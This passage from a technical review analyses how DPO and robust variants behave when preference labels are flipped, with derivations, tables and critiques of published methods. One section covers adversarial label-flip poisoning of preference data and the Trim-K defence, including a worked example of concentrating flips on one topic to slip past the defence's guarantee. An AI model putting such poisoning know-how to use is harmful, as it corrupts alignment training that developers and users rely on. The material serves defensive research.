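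### Assuming too high a rate

Developers rarely know the flip rate, so it would be useful if overestimating it did no harm. Wang and colleagues claim this property and call it "parameter downward compatibility". They prove that the loss still reaches the unbiased solution if the true rate is at or below ε̂, and conclude that developers need only set *a* high enough to cover the possible noise.

The proof assumes that the clean preference is certain, so p = 1 for every pair and the correct margin is infinite. When the true flip rate is below ε̂, the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so its minimizer is also infinite. The single-pair simulation also assumes p = 1, so it cannot show what happens to pairs with p < 1.

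Under the Bradley–Terry model, most pairs have p below 1, and the result fails. The table shows the probability the model learns when no labels are flipped but the assumed flip rate is ε̂ = 0.2. It also shows how often a policy with β = 0.5 would then choose the better response if the reference policy gave both equal probability.

| Clean probability | Learned probability | Policy from the clean value | Policy from the learned value |
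|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 60% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.85 | no finite margin | 97% | 100% |

No pair with p of 0.8 or more has a finite best margin, so minimizing the loss no longer separates strong preferences from overwhelming ones. With unlimited data, the backward correction produces exactly the same error. The margin grows much more slowly under prediction correction because the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows. If we run gradient descent on the pair with p = 0.85 alone, with a learning rate of 1, the margin after 1,000 steps is about 5.3 under prediction correction and about 86 under the backward correction. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore less harmful under prediction correction than in rDPO, though it still does some harm.

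The loss still preserves the order of a single pair, as the backward correction does. Wang and colleagues prove the general version, that the loss is classification-calibrated, and bound the classification error by the excess loss. At ε = ε̂ = 0.2, an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best on clean labels corresponds to one within 6 points of the best on recorded labels. To guarantee this, the bound requires an average loss within 0.0018 of the lowest that any scoring of the pairs could reach. A reward model may never get that close, because it can score pairs only by reward differences.

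Wang and colleagues extend the claim to pair-dependent noise, where a single assumed flip rate would be enough if it exceeded the highest flip rate of any pair. This extension also assumes that the true winner of each pair is certain.

### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's own proposal needs no flip rate. For pairs, their generalized cross-entropy is

ℓ(z) = (1 − σ(z)^k)/k,

with an exponent k between 0 and 1 (they call it q). As k approaches 0 this becomes the logistic loss, and at k = 1 it is 1 − σ(z), the sigmoid loss. They refer to that end as the mean absolute error or the unhinged loss, because it is linear in the predicted probability, though it is not linear in the margin.

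The reason to compromise between the mean absolute error and cross-entropy is that the mean absolute error, though symmetric, trains badly on hard problems. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, a network trained on clean labels with the mean absolute error reached at most 38.3 percent test accuracy in 2,000 epochs. Cross-entropy passed that after seven epochs. The mean absolute error gives less weight to difficult examples than cross-entropy does, and with many classes a new network finds nearly every example difficult. The problem is smaller for pairs, because a model with no information already gives the right answer a probability of one half.

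The slope of the generalized loss is σ(z)^k times that of the logistic loss. With k = 0.7, which Zhang and Sabuncu use to illustrate training with 40 percent of labels flipped, the slope at a margin of −3 has magnitude 0.11, compared with 0.95 for the logistic loss.

For two classes, their bounds on ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) are (2 − 2^(1−k))/k and 1/k. Putting these into the formula for bounded losses gives their result on the excess clean risk:

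R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ ε(2^(1−k) − 1) / [k(1 − 2ε)].

| Exponent k | Bound at ε = 0.2 | Bound at ε = 0.4 | Loss of a model that scores all responses equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When 40 percent of the labels are flipped, the bounds for k = 0.5 and k = 0.7 are larger than the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so they give no useful guarantee.

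A comparison of two models shows the effect of the missing symmetry. Suppose every pair has a certain winner and k = 0.7. The first model orders 90 percent of pairs correctly and the rest wrongly, with a margin of 5 on every pair. The second scores all responses equally. On clean labels their risks are 0.14 and 0.55. At ε = 0.4 their recorded risks are 0.59 and 0.55, so the second model looks better even though it ranks nothing. If the first model shrinks its margins to 1, its recorded risk falls to 0.52, below the second model's. The flips penalize the first model's confidence rather than its ranking, as they do under the logistic loss.

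With unlimited data, the loss on a pair is lowest at

z = log(q/(1 − q)) / (1 − k).

This is the logistic loss's solution multiplied by 1/(1 − k), which is 3.3 at k = 0.7. For a policy that can fit every pair, this is equivalent to running plain DPO with β multiplied by 1 − k. Like any change of β, it can offset the shrinkage from flips only for pairs of one preference strength. At ε = 0.2, the offset requires k = 0.4 for small reward differences and about 0.7 for a pair with p = 0.99. Any advantage over plain DPO with a rescaled β must therefore come on finite data, from limiting the influence of labels the network would otherwise memorize.

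Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated loss that is constant, and so has no gradient, whenever the predicted probability of the label is at or below a threshold. For two classes, their bound requires a threshold of at least 0.5. In DPO, every pair starts at exactly 0.5, so the truncated loss would have no gradient on any pair at the first step. They notice a milder form of this problem with ten classes and handle it by alternating between training and pruning. A DPO run would need some ordinary training before truncation.

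### ROPO's mixture

Liang and colleagues mix the two ends directly. They wanted the weight of a pair to fall once the model strongly disagrees with its label, and chose the slope

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−z) · (1 + ασ(z)),

where the first factor sets the maximum to 1. Integrating gives the ROPO loss, a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses. In their main experiments α = 14, so

ℓ(z) = 0.25 · log(1 + e^(−z)) + 3.48 · 1/(1 + e^z).

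This loss is unbounded because its logistic part keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. The slope at very negative margins therefore stays above a minimum, which is about ½, ¼ and ⅛ for the tested values α = 6, 14 and 30. The loss includes the logistic part because the sigmoid part alone recovers only the order.

The logistic part gives each pair a finite best margin, but that margin is too large. On clean labels with p = 0.6, the ROPO loss is lowest at σ(z) = 0.88, and even with 20 percent of labels flipped it is lowest at 0.81. The error is largest for close preferences, because the sigmoid part pushes every pair toward certainty and only the small logistic part counteracts this.

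ROPO also uses its loss as a filter, repeatedly discarding the pairs with the highest loss, so flipped labels need to have higher losses than correct ones before training has converged. Liang and colleagues derive how close the model's probabilities must be to their optimum for this to happen. With 30 percent flips and two pairs at p = 0.6, the probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum under the logistic loss, but only within 50 under the sigmoid loss. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, 60 percent of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34 percent under DPO.

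However, the derivation counts a label as clean only if it favors the more likely winner. If one response is preferred with probability 0.6, four in ten honest votes go to the other, and a filter based on this definition discards them along with the flipped labels.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, start from the influence function, the standard tool of robust statistics, which measures how fast the fitted parameters move when we add a small share of bad data. They call a loss redescending if this influence goes to zero as the bad data becomes more extreme. For preferences, the extreme case is a flipped label on a pair where the model's reward for the rejected response grows without bound.

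Under DPO, the influence approaches a constant above zero in this limit. Smoothing lowers the constant and rDPO raises it. Their method, Hölder-DPO, minimizes the average of

−(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ),

with γ = 2 by default. Their theorem shows that the influence of a flipped label then carries an extra factor σ(z)^γ, which goes to zero as z becomes very negative. The theorem requires the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities to be bounded.

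This guarantee is narrower than "provably robust" suggests. The influence function is a first-order approximation around clean data, so it describes the effect of flipping a small share of labels, not 40 percent of them. It also gives little information about flips on close pairs, where σ(z) is near one half and the extra factor is about a quarter.

The sigmoid loss, generalized cross-entropy and prediction correction also have slopes that vanish at very negative margins, so the 2017 reward model of Christiano and colleagues already had this property. The influence should also vanish for Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant of DPO, although Fujisawa and colleagues list it among the methods that lack the property. Minimizing its objective, −β′ log E[σ(z)^(1/β′)], means maximizing the average of σ(z)^(1/β′), which for β′ above 1 is equivalent to minimizing generalized cross-entropy with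 k = 1/β′.

Hölder-DPO's default loss, with γ = 2, is −3σ(z)² + 2σ(z)³. Its values at z and −z always sum to −1, so it is a symmetric loss, and the theorem for symmetric losses covers it at any flip rate below one half. This is a stronger reason to expect Hölder-DPO to resist random flips, though the paper doesn't mention it.

It also has their main defect, the lack of a finite best margin, so the trained model doesn't estimate the clean preference probabilities, contrary to the paper's claim. The symmetry arises because the implementation replaces the theory's sum over both possible labels of a pair with an average over the recorded labels, an approximation that Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge is coarse. With the full sum, the loss would be lowest at σ(z) = q, the same biased probability that DPO learns.

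At γ = 1, the loss is lowest at σ(z) = q, as in DPO, so flips shrink the margins. When γ is above 2, a pair can become stuck on the wrong side. For example, with γ = 4 and 74 percent of labels favoring a, the margin for a keeps falling once it is below −0.52. In their movie-review experiment with 40 percent flips, γ = 1 gave the lowest average reward, 0.90, and values from 2 to 8 gave 0.94 to 0.96. These results fit the analysis and suggest that few pairs became stuck.

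The table compares the losses at the settings discussed above. The first two columns give each loss's slope for a label the model disagrees with and for one it agrees with. The last two give the best log-odds for two pairs after 20 percent of labels are flipped.

| Loss | Slope at margin −3 | Slope at margin 3 | Pair with clean log-odds 0.41 | Pair with clean log-odds 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
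| Logistic (DPO) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| UDPO, ε̂ = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, k = 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 3.49 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 1.48 | 3.32 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no limit | no limit |

Only UDPO recovers the clean values, and only because its assumed flip rate is exactly right. The ratio of the first two columns is the number of correct labels needed to balance one flipped label at that margin. It is 20 for the logistic loss, about 3.4 for UDPO, about 2.4 for the next two losses, and 1 for Hölder-DPO.

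Hölder-DPO also comes with an estimate of the flip rate. After training, one averages the model's probabilities for the recorded labels and calculates

ε̂ = 1 − mean(σ) · mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, this equals the share of flipped labels. The theory behind it similarly assumes that the average of σ^γ over flipped labels is close to zero under the true model. That assumption fails on close pairs. For a pair with p = 0.7 and γ = 2, the average is 0.21 for flipped labels and 0.37 for clean ones.

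As a result, the estimator counts real disagreement between annotators as noise. Suppose a dataset has no flips and equal numbers of pairs with p = 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6. A model that predicts these probabilities perfectly gives an estimated flip rate of 16 percent. A model with very wide margins, which the default loss leads to, gives 22 percent. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, and close calls alone could account for much of that figure. In the flagged pairs they inspected, the model often should have refused the prompt but both responses complied, so neither was clearly better.

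The estimated flip rate also depends on γ. With 40 percent of labels flipped on purpose, the estimate was 24 percent at γ = 2 and 44 percent at γ = 8. Of the labels the method flagged, 93 percent were real flips at γ = 2 and 79 percent at γ = 8. In the movie-review data, unlike in HH-RLHF, a sentiment classifier decides every winner and the researchers removed close pairs, so any label that disagrees with a good model really is a flip. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats minority opinions as noise, and they advise against using it for questions on which people legitimately differ.

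## When the chance of a flip depends on the pair

The proofs for corrected, symmetric and bounded losses mostly assume that every pair has the same flip rate. Real annotators probably make more errors on some pairs than on others, and the right remedy depends on which pairs they get wrong. If the errors are mainly on close pairs, plain DPO can do better than a corrected loss. If annotators get most labels on some topic wrong, no choice of loss will help.

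### Why annotators err more on close pairs

In a standard model of choice, an annotator perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. The noise often changes the winner when the rewards are close and rarely does when they are far apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a version in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale τ. Response a then beats response b with probability σ((r(a) − r(b))/τ), which is the Bradley–Terry model when τ = 1. A larger τ makes the annotator less sensitive to reward differences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) raises τ to simulate annotator errors in labels that record which of two preferences is stronger.

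Suppose the clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, but the annotators have τ = 2, so they are half as sensitive. For a reward gap of 0.5, the clean probability p is 0.62 and the recorded probability q is 0.56. Solving q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p for the flip rate gives

ε = (p − q) / (2p − 1),

which is 0.060/0.245, or about 25 percent. For a gap of 3, p is 0.95, q is 0.82, and the flip rate is 15 percent. With τ = 2 the formula simplifies to ε = q(1 − q), so the rate is highest, at 25 percent, for equally good responses and falls toward zero as the gap grows. The close pair has the higher flip rate even though its probability moved by only 6 points, compared with 14 for the clear pair. Flipping the result of a near coin toss hardly changes the odds, so it takes many flips to move them.

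There is less direct evidence that human annotators behave this way. Pan and colleagues say that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates teachers who make more errors when two recordings of an agent's behavior are similar, and argues that these errors are harder for existing denoising methods to detect than uniform ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines real annotators and reports that, in the PRISM dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated. This suggests that unreliable labels don't come only from a few careless people, but it doesn't show how often preferences are reversed or whether reversals are more common for close pairs.

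### What each method does with these labels

Plain DPO handles the half-sensitive annotators well. Their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with every reward halved, so the learned reward differences are consistent with one another and rank the responses correctly, whichever pairs the annotators compare. Halving β then gives the same policy as clean labels. Generalized cross-entropy with k = 0.5 also works, because it doubles the learned log-odds. But a developer can't tell from the labels that the rewards need doubling, since insensitive annotators and small rewards produce the same data.

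A correction that assumes a single flip rate ε̂ does worse, because it is right only for pairs whose flip rate equals ε̂. The table shows the reward differences that a model learns from the corrected losses with unlimited data.

| True gap | Flip rate | Plain DPO | ε̂ = 0.15 | ε̂ = 0.20 | ε̂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 23.5% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
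| 2 | 19.7% | 1.00 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 14.9% | 1.50 | 3.02 | no limit | no limit |

If half the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half a gap of 3, the average flip rate is about 20 percent. A developer who measures that average exactly and uses it as ε̂ undercorrects the close pairs, which get 0.42 instead of 0.5, and overcorrects the clear ones, whose margins grow without limit. Assuming a rate at least as high as that of any pair, as Wang and colleagues suggest, gives the results in the last column, where even a gap of 2 becomes 3.23.

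The correction can also put responses in the wrong order. Suppose responses a, b, c and d have rewards 2.5, 2.8, 1.4 and 0, and annotators compare only a with d, b with c, and c with d. Plain DPO places a 1.25 above d and b 1.40 above d, so it correctly ranks b above a. With ε̂ = 0.2, the correction stretches the large gap between a and d more than the two smaller gaps that separate b from d. It places a 3.24 above d and b only 2.53 above d, which reverses their order. Under constant noise, the same correction would fix a ranking that plain DPO gets wrong. A developer who doesn't know which kind of noise the dataset contains can't tell which ranking to trust.

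Wang and colleagues tested their loss on pair-dependent flips. They used a trained reward model to score the responses in HH-RLHF, made flips more likely where the scores were close, and scaled the rates to average 20 or 40 percent. They report excellent performance. But an average of 40 percent leaves little room for the rates to vary. If half the pairs had a rate of 25 percent, the other half would need 55 percent, and most of their labels would be wrong.

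### Symmetric losses weight the pairs

When the flip rate varies, a symmetric loss no longer gives every pair the same weight. Repeating the earlier derivation with a separate rate ε(x) for each pair x gives

R̃ = E[(1 − 2ε(x)) · ℓ(z)] + K · E[ε(x)],

where z is the margin in favor of the clean label. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so training minimizes the clean risk with a weight of 1 − 2ε(x) on each pair. For the half-sensitive annotators, the weight is 0.51 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.70 at a gap of 3. The weights are harmless for a model that can score every pair separately, since each pair's best score stays the same as long as its weight is positive.

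A restricted model has to get some pairs wrong, and the weights can change which ones. For example, suppose a reward model scores responses by length alone, every clean winner is certain, and the longer response is better in 55 percent of pairs. On clean labels, the model should favor longer responses, with an error rate of 45 percent. If annotators flip 25 percent of labels where the longer response is better and 15 percent where the shorter one is, favoring longer responses contradicts 0.55 · 0.25 + 0.45 · 0.85 = 52 percent of the recorded labels. Training then produces a model that favors shorter responses, which is wrong on 55 percent of clean labels.

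Ghosh and colleagues bound this damage. If the best model in the class has clean risk R, the model trained on recorded labels has a clean risk of at most R/(1 − 2ε_max), where ε_max is the highest flip rate of any pair. When the highest rate is 40 percent, the bound is five times R. In the length example it is 0.90, which is too loose to be useful, but it is informative when R is close to zero. When R is zero, flips do no harm, even to a restricted model. The sigmoid loss never reaches zero, but they prove that a sufficiently steep version of it is also tolerant if some model in the class classifies all the clean data correctly.

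Clean labels under the Bradley–Terry model are partly random, which seems to rule out a clean risk of zero. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by redefining the clean label as the more probable one and counting all other variation as noise. For preferences, the clean winner would then always be the response with the higher reward. The half-sensitive annotators would have flip rates of 44 percent at a reward gap of 0.5 and 18 percent at a gap of 3, all below one half. A reward model that can order every pair correctly would then be tolerant of the noise, but the guarantee covers only the order, because the new definition discards the strength of each preference.

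### What the classical theory preserves

Menon and colleagues proved the main positive results for noise that varies from one input to the next. As with symmetric flips, the more probable winner of each pair stays the same if every flip rate is below one half, so the best classifier doesn't change. They also proved that if a model's error rate on recorded labels is within δ of the best possible, its error rate on clean labels is within δ/(1 − 2ε_max) of the best possible, where ε_max is the highest flip rate. If δ is 2 percentage points, the error rate on clean labels is at most 4 points above the best possible when ε_max is 25 percent, and at most 10 points above it when ε_max is 40 percent. At 49 percent the bound is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

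This result requires the flip rate to be the same whichever response is the clean winner. The condition fails if an annotator reverses 40 percent of one response's wins and none of the other's, or if a judge favors long answers.

The theorem applies only to the threshold at one half. For any other threshold t, the clean probability p is above t exactly when q is above t + ε(x)(1 − 2t), which depends on the unknown flip rate. If a developer wants to keep only strong preferences, with p above 0.8, a pair with q = 0.7 has p = 0.75 if its flip rate is 10 percent and p = 1 if its flip rate is 30 percent. The developer therefore can't tell from the recorded probability alone whether to keep the pair.

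Sorting pairs by how strongly people prefer one response is also harder than finding the winners. Menon and colleagues prove that flips preserve this order if the flip rate never rises as p moves away from ½ in either direction. The half-sensitive annotators satisfy this condition. If the flip rate also depends on the clean label, the result also requires a condition on the difference between the two labels' rates.

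Label errors on clear pairs can make the learned ranking wrong. Suppose responses a, b and d have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare a with d and b with d, but never a with b. If they flip 40 percent of labels on the first pair, perhaps because a is long and technical, and none on the second, the labels favor a over d with probability 0.58 and b over d with probability 0.73. The logistic loss then puts a only 0.31 above d but b 1.00 above it, so b ranks ahead of a. The sigmoid loss doesn't fix this, since it pulls b above d three times as strongly as it pulls a above d. The ranking is wrong even though both flip rates are below one half and both pairs still have the right winner.

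Flips that preserve the order of pairs can still put responses in the wrong order. Constant noise meets Menon and colleagues' condition, yet it put b above a in the earlier four-response example.

Menon and colleagues also describe the Isotron, an algorithm for this kind of noise. It learns a linear score and an increasing curve that converts the score into a recorded probability, without needing the flip rates. They tested it on images of the digits 6 and 7, after removing ambiguous ones, and flipped labels more often near the boundary between the digits.

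| Labels flipped | Least squares, clean accuracy | Isotron, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 39% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| 45% | 68.7% | 80.9% |

A reward model could similarly learn the curve that maps reward difference to win probability instead of assuming the logistic function. For any pair, the curve would have to give the two responses win probabilities that sum to one.

These theorems assume unlimited data. Liu suggests that flip rates may be higher for rare inputs, because people find unusual cases harder to recognize and label. Rare inputs also have the fewest labels to average over.

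### Learning a flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose to estimate the rate for each pair during training. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), applies prediction correction with a separate rate for every pair:

−log[(1 − ε(x))σ(z) + ε(x)σ(−z)].

A small logistic model predicts ε(x) from six features of the pair: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the policy, and of their implied rewards. Because the differences are absolute, swapping the responses leaves every feature unchanged. The model can therefore learn that annotators err more when one answer is much longer, but it can't learn that they err only when the better answer is the shorter one, as a judge who favors wordy answers would.

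Training starts with a warmup in which the flip model learns from the policy's early predictions, before the policy has memorized wrong labels. The two models then take turns, each training for a few dozen batches while the other stays fixed.

The estimated flip rate ε(x) determines how strongly a label affects the policy. When the policy gives both responses an equal chance of winning, the label pushes it toward the recorded winner with weight ½ − ε(x). This weight is 0.5 when the estimated rate is zero, as in plain DPO, 0.3 at a rate of 0.2, and zero at a rate of one half. At a rate of 0.9 it is −0.4, so training pushes the policy toward the recorded loser.

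Xu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first, on consistency, is that minimizing the FA-DPO loss on recorded labels gives the same solution as minimizing the DPO loss on clean ones. It requires the true flip rate of every pair, and no rate may be exactly one half. Its proof also relies on the theorem for prediction correction, which assumes that the model can represent the clean probabilities. The second theorem is that gradient descent finds the right flip model quickly if the policy already predicts the clean probability of every pair correctly. Its proof excludes pairs with p = ½, since a flip rate has no effect on them.

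Each theorem thus assumes the quantity that the other one estimates. Neither shows that alternating between the two models leads to the right answer when both start out wrong. Alternating can't do this in general for the half-sensitive annotators, because small rewards without flips fit their labels equally well.

The experimental results look much better than the theory suggests. Xu and colleagues measured how often the policy ordered clean test pairs correctly, and how often an AI judge preferred the policy's responses to those of the model before preference training.

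| Model and data | Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 59.0 |

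The methods that assume a single flip rate performed poorly on these flips. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and 40 percent of labels flipped, rDPO ordered 47.7 percent of pairs correctly, worse than guessing, and ROPO ordered 54.1 percent correctly.

However, the injected flips are unusually easy to undo. Xu and colleagues built a logistic flip model on features of the same kind, adjusted it until the chosen share of pairs had a predicted flip probability of at least 0.8, then flipped all of those pairs. The true flip rate is therefore 1 for some pairs and 0 for the rest, and a flip model that learns which pairs were flipped can reverse their labels and recover nearly clean data. They made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Even so, with Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, accuracy was higher at 40 percent flips than at 10 percent (70.8 against 67.2), which would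 be odd if the flips left real uncertainty about the correct labels. With half-sensitive annotators, no flip rate exceeds 25 percent, so no feature can show that a label is probably wrong. Before injecting flips into UltraFeedback, they also removed pairs with similar scores, where we would expect human errors.

The results without injected flips are better evidence about ordinary annotation errors. In those results, FA-DPO was 4.8 points more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback but had the same win rate.

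The method also depends heavily on its starting point. On HH_Golden with 20 percent flips, when training alternated 20 batches for the flip model with 50 for the policy, accuracy was 98.4 percent after a warmup and 77.0 percent without one. This fits the second theorem's assumption, since the flip model can learn only from a policy that is already mostly right.

### When most of the labels are wrong

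No method here recovers a preference that most of its recorded labels contradict. Suppose the clean probability that a is preferred is p = 0.9 and the flip rate is ε = 0.7. Then the probability that a recorded label favors a is q = 0.7 − 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.34. A clean probability of 0.1 with a flip rate of 0.3 also gives q = 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.34. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε always leaves q unchanged, so labels on this pair can't distinguish the two cases, however many there are. Under the usual assumption that ε is below one half, we would infer the second case, which is wrong here. A symmetric loss gives the pair a weight of 1 − 2ε = −0.4, so training favors the wrong ordering.

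Information from outside the pair can show whether its label is flipped. FA-DPO succeeds on labels that are always flipped because at least 60 percent of the labels in the dataset are right, and the policy can apply what it learned from them to the flipped pairs. This works if the flipped pairs follow the same standard of quality as the others. If annotators misjudge one specialized topic, such as drug interactions, pairs about cooking or poetry won't reveal the error. The developer then needs labels on that topic from someone more reliable.

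Label noise is easier to handle when it varies by annotator than when it varies by topic. Suppose one annotator in ten reverses 80 percent of labels and the others reverse 5 percent. If the developer assigns pairs at random, every pair has a flip rate of 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 12.5 percent, and the theory for symmetric noise applies. If one of the unreliable annotators labels all the medical questions, 80 percent of those labels are reversed and the model learns most of the medical preferences backward. Random assignment adds no expense, but it requires every annotator to be able to judge every topic.

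### Flips chosen by an adversary

An attacker with access to the dataset can choose which labels to reverse. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who flips at most K of N labels. The defender knows an upper limit on K but has no clean labels.

The analysis assumes a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. If v is the feature difference between the recorded winner and loser, the gradient of the DPO loss on the pair is −β(1 − σ(z))v, and after a flip it is βσ(z)v. The difference is βv at every stage of training. The defender can therefore calculate how much a flip would change each pair's gradient, β times the length of v, before training starts and without knowing which labels are false.

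Their defense, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest potential effect and trains DPO on the rest. A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs at reduced weight. For Trim-K, they prove that whichever K labels the attacker flips, the training gradient stays within

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

of the gradient on the full clean dataset. Here S is the sum of the K largest potential effects, and δ is the next largest. The first term covers the information lost by deleting pairs, and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss limits how far the parameters can move, and this in turn limits the change in the policy.

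The guarantee holds for any attack within the budget, but it is weak. Flipping K labels moves the average gradient of plain, undefended DPO by at most S/N, which is smaller than the bound for Trim-K. Trimming can still help when the deleted pairs resemble the rest, because the real loss of information is then below its worst case, but the bound alone doesn't show this advantage. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank defenses. They also assume that training stays in a bounded region and that the defender doesn't underestimate K.

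They tested the defense on the SHP dataset, with 160,000 training pairs and 30 percent of the labels flipped, which they describe as a stress test. They measured divergence from a policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest potential effect, plain DPO scored 0.155, Soft-Trim-K 0.064 and Trim-K 0.018. This is the most favorable case for Trim-K, because it deletes the pairs that the attack targets. Against an attack that steers the policy toward a chosen target, they added a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. DPO with this penalty scored 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered the score only to 0.118. At smaller attack budgets, trimming and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

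A limit on the total number of flips isn't enough, because an attacker can concentrate them on one topic. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 concern one topic with its own feature, and the attacker flips 600 of those. The flips affect 0.6 percent of all labels but 60 percent of the labels on that topic. If every pair has the same potential effect, Trim-K doesn't prioritize deleting the flipped pairs. With β = 1 and feature differences of length 1, the gradient bound is 0.018. The curvature along the topic's feature is at most 0.0025, because only 1 percent of the pairs contribute to it. The guarantee therefore allows the log-odds on that topic to shift by about 7, while a shift of 2.2 is enough to turn a 90 percent preference into an even one.

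## How many noisy pairs are needed

Even when a developer knows the flip rate ε and uses the right correction, each recorded label carries less information than a clean one, so the developer needs more pairs. The guarantee for SymPO assumes unlimited data, so it can't be used to work out how many more. The finite-sample theorems that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove for rDPO imply that flips multiply the number of pairs needed by 1/(1−2ε)². That factor is about right for close comparisons and too low for clear ones.

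### The theorems for rDPO

Suppose the policy is log-linear in d features, like a language model whose last layer is the only part in training. Let θ* be the weights of the best policy and θ̂ the weights that rDPO learns from n pairs. If the features of the training pairs vary in every direction, then with high probability

error(θ̂) ≤ C/(γβ(1−2ε)) · √(d/n).

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the scores that θ̂ and θ* give to the training pairs, and C is an unspecified constant. The quantity γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function at any margin the model can produce. It is 0.09 if margins stay below 2.2 and 0.007 if they can reach 5. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the error, and flips multiply it by 1/(1−2ε).

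A further theorem converts this error into lost reward:

r*(π*) − r*(π̂) ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · error(θ̂).

Here π* is the best policy, π̂ is the trained one, and r_max is the largest possible reward. The number κ measures how well the reference policy covers the feature space. It is the largest ratio, over all features and policies, of a feature's variance under another policy to its variance under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy cites a source in one response out of 1,000, and a better policy would do so in half of them. The variances are about 0.001 and 0.25, so κ is at least 250. The number of pairs needed for a given reward gap is proportional to κ, so poor coverage of this one feature increases that number far more than flipping 20 percent of the labels does.

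The guarantee assumes that ε is known exactly, that features and weights are bounded, and that pairs are independent draws from the reference policy. If the training pairs don't vary in every direction, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. For a neural network trained in all its layers, the bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as pairs are added.

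Assuming the wrong flip rate also causes an error that more data can't remove. In the earlier example with p = 0.8 and a true rate of 0.2, assuming ε̂ = 0.1 made the log-odds 0.42 too low. After about 50 labels, this bias is larger than the standard error, and improving the estimate of ε helps more than adding labels.

The bound can't tell a developer how many pairs to collect in absolute terms. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues expect κ to be of order d in favorable cases, which makes n proportional to d². A model with 4,096 features in its last layer would need about 17 million pairs before the constants and γ enter, and real preference datasets are much smaller. But the ratio between noisy and clean data doesn't depend on those quantities:

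| Flip rate ε | Error with the same data | Data for the same error | Clean pairs that 10,000 recorded pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 5 times | 25 times | 400 |

### Whether a better method could need less

The theorems cover only the corrected loss, so another method might in principle avoid the squared factor. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* proves that, for any method, n noisy labels are at most as informative as (1−2ε)n clean ones. At ε = 0.4, every method would then need at least 5 times as much data as with clean labels, whereas the corrected loss needs 25 times as much. The paper does not determine which of its bounds is loose.

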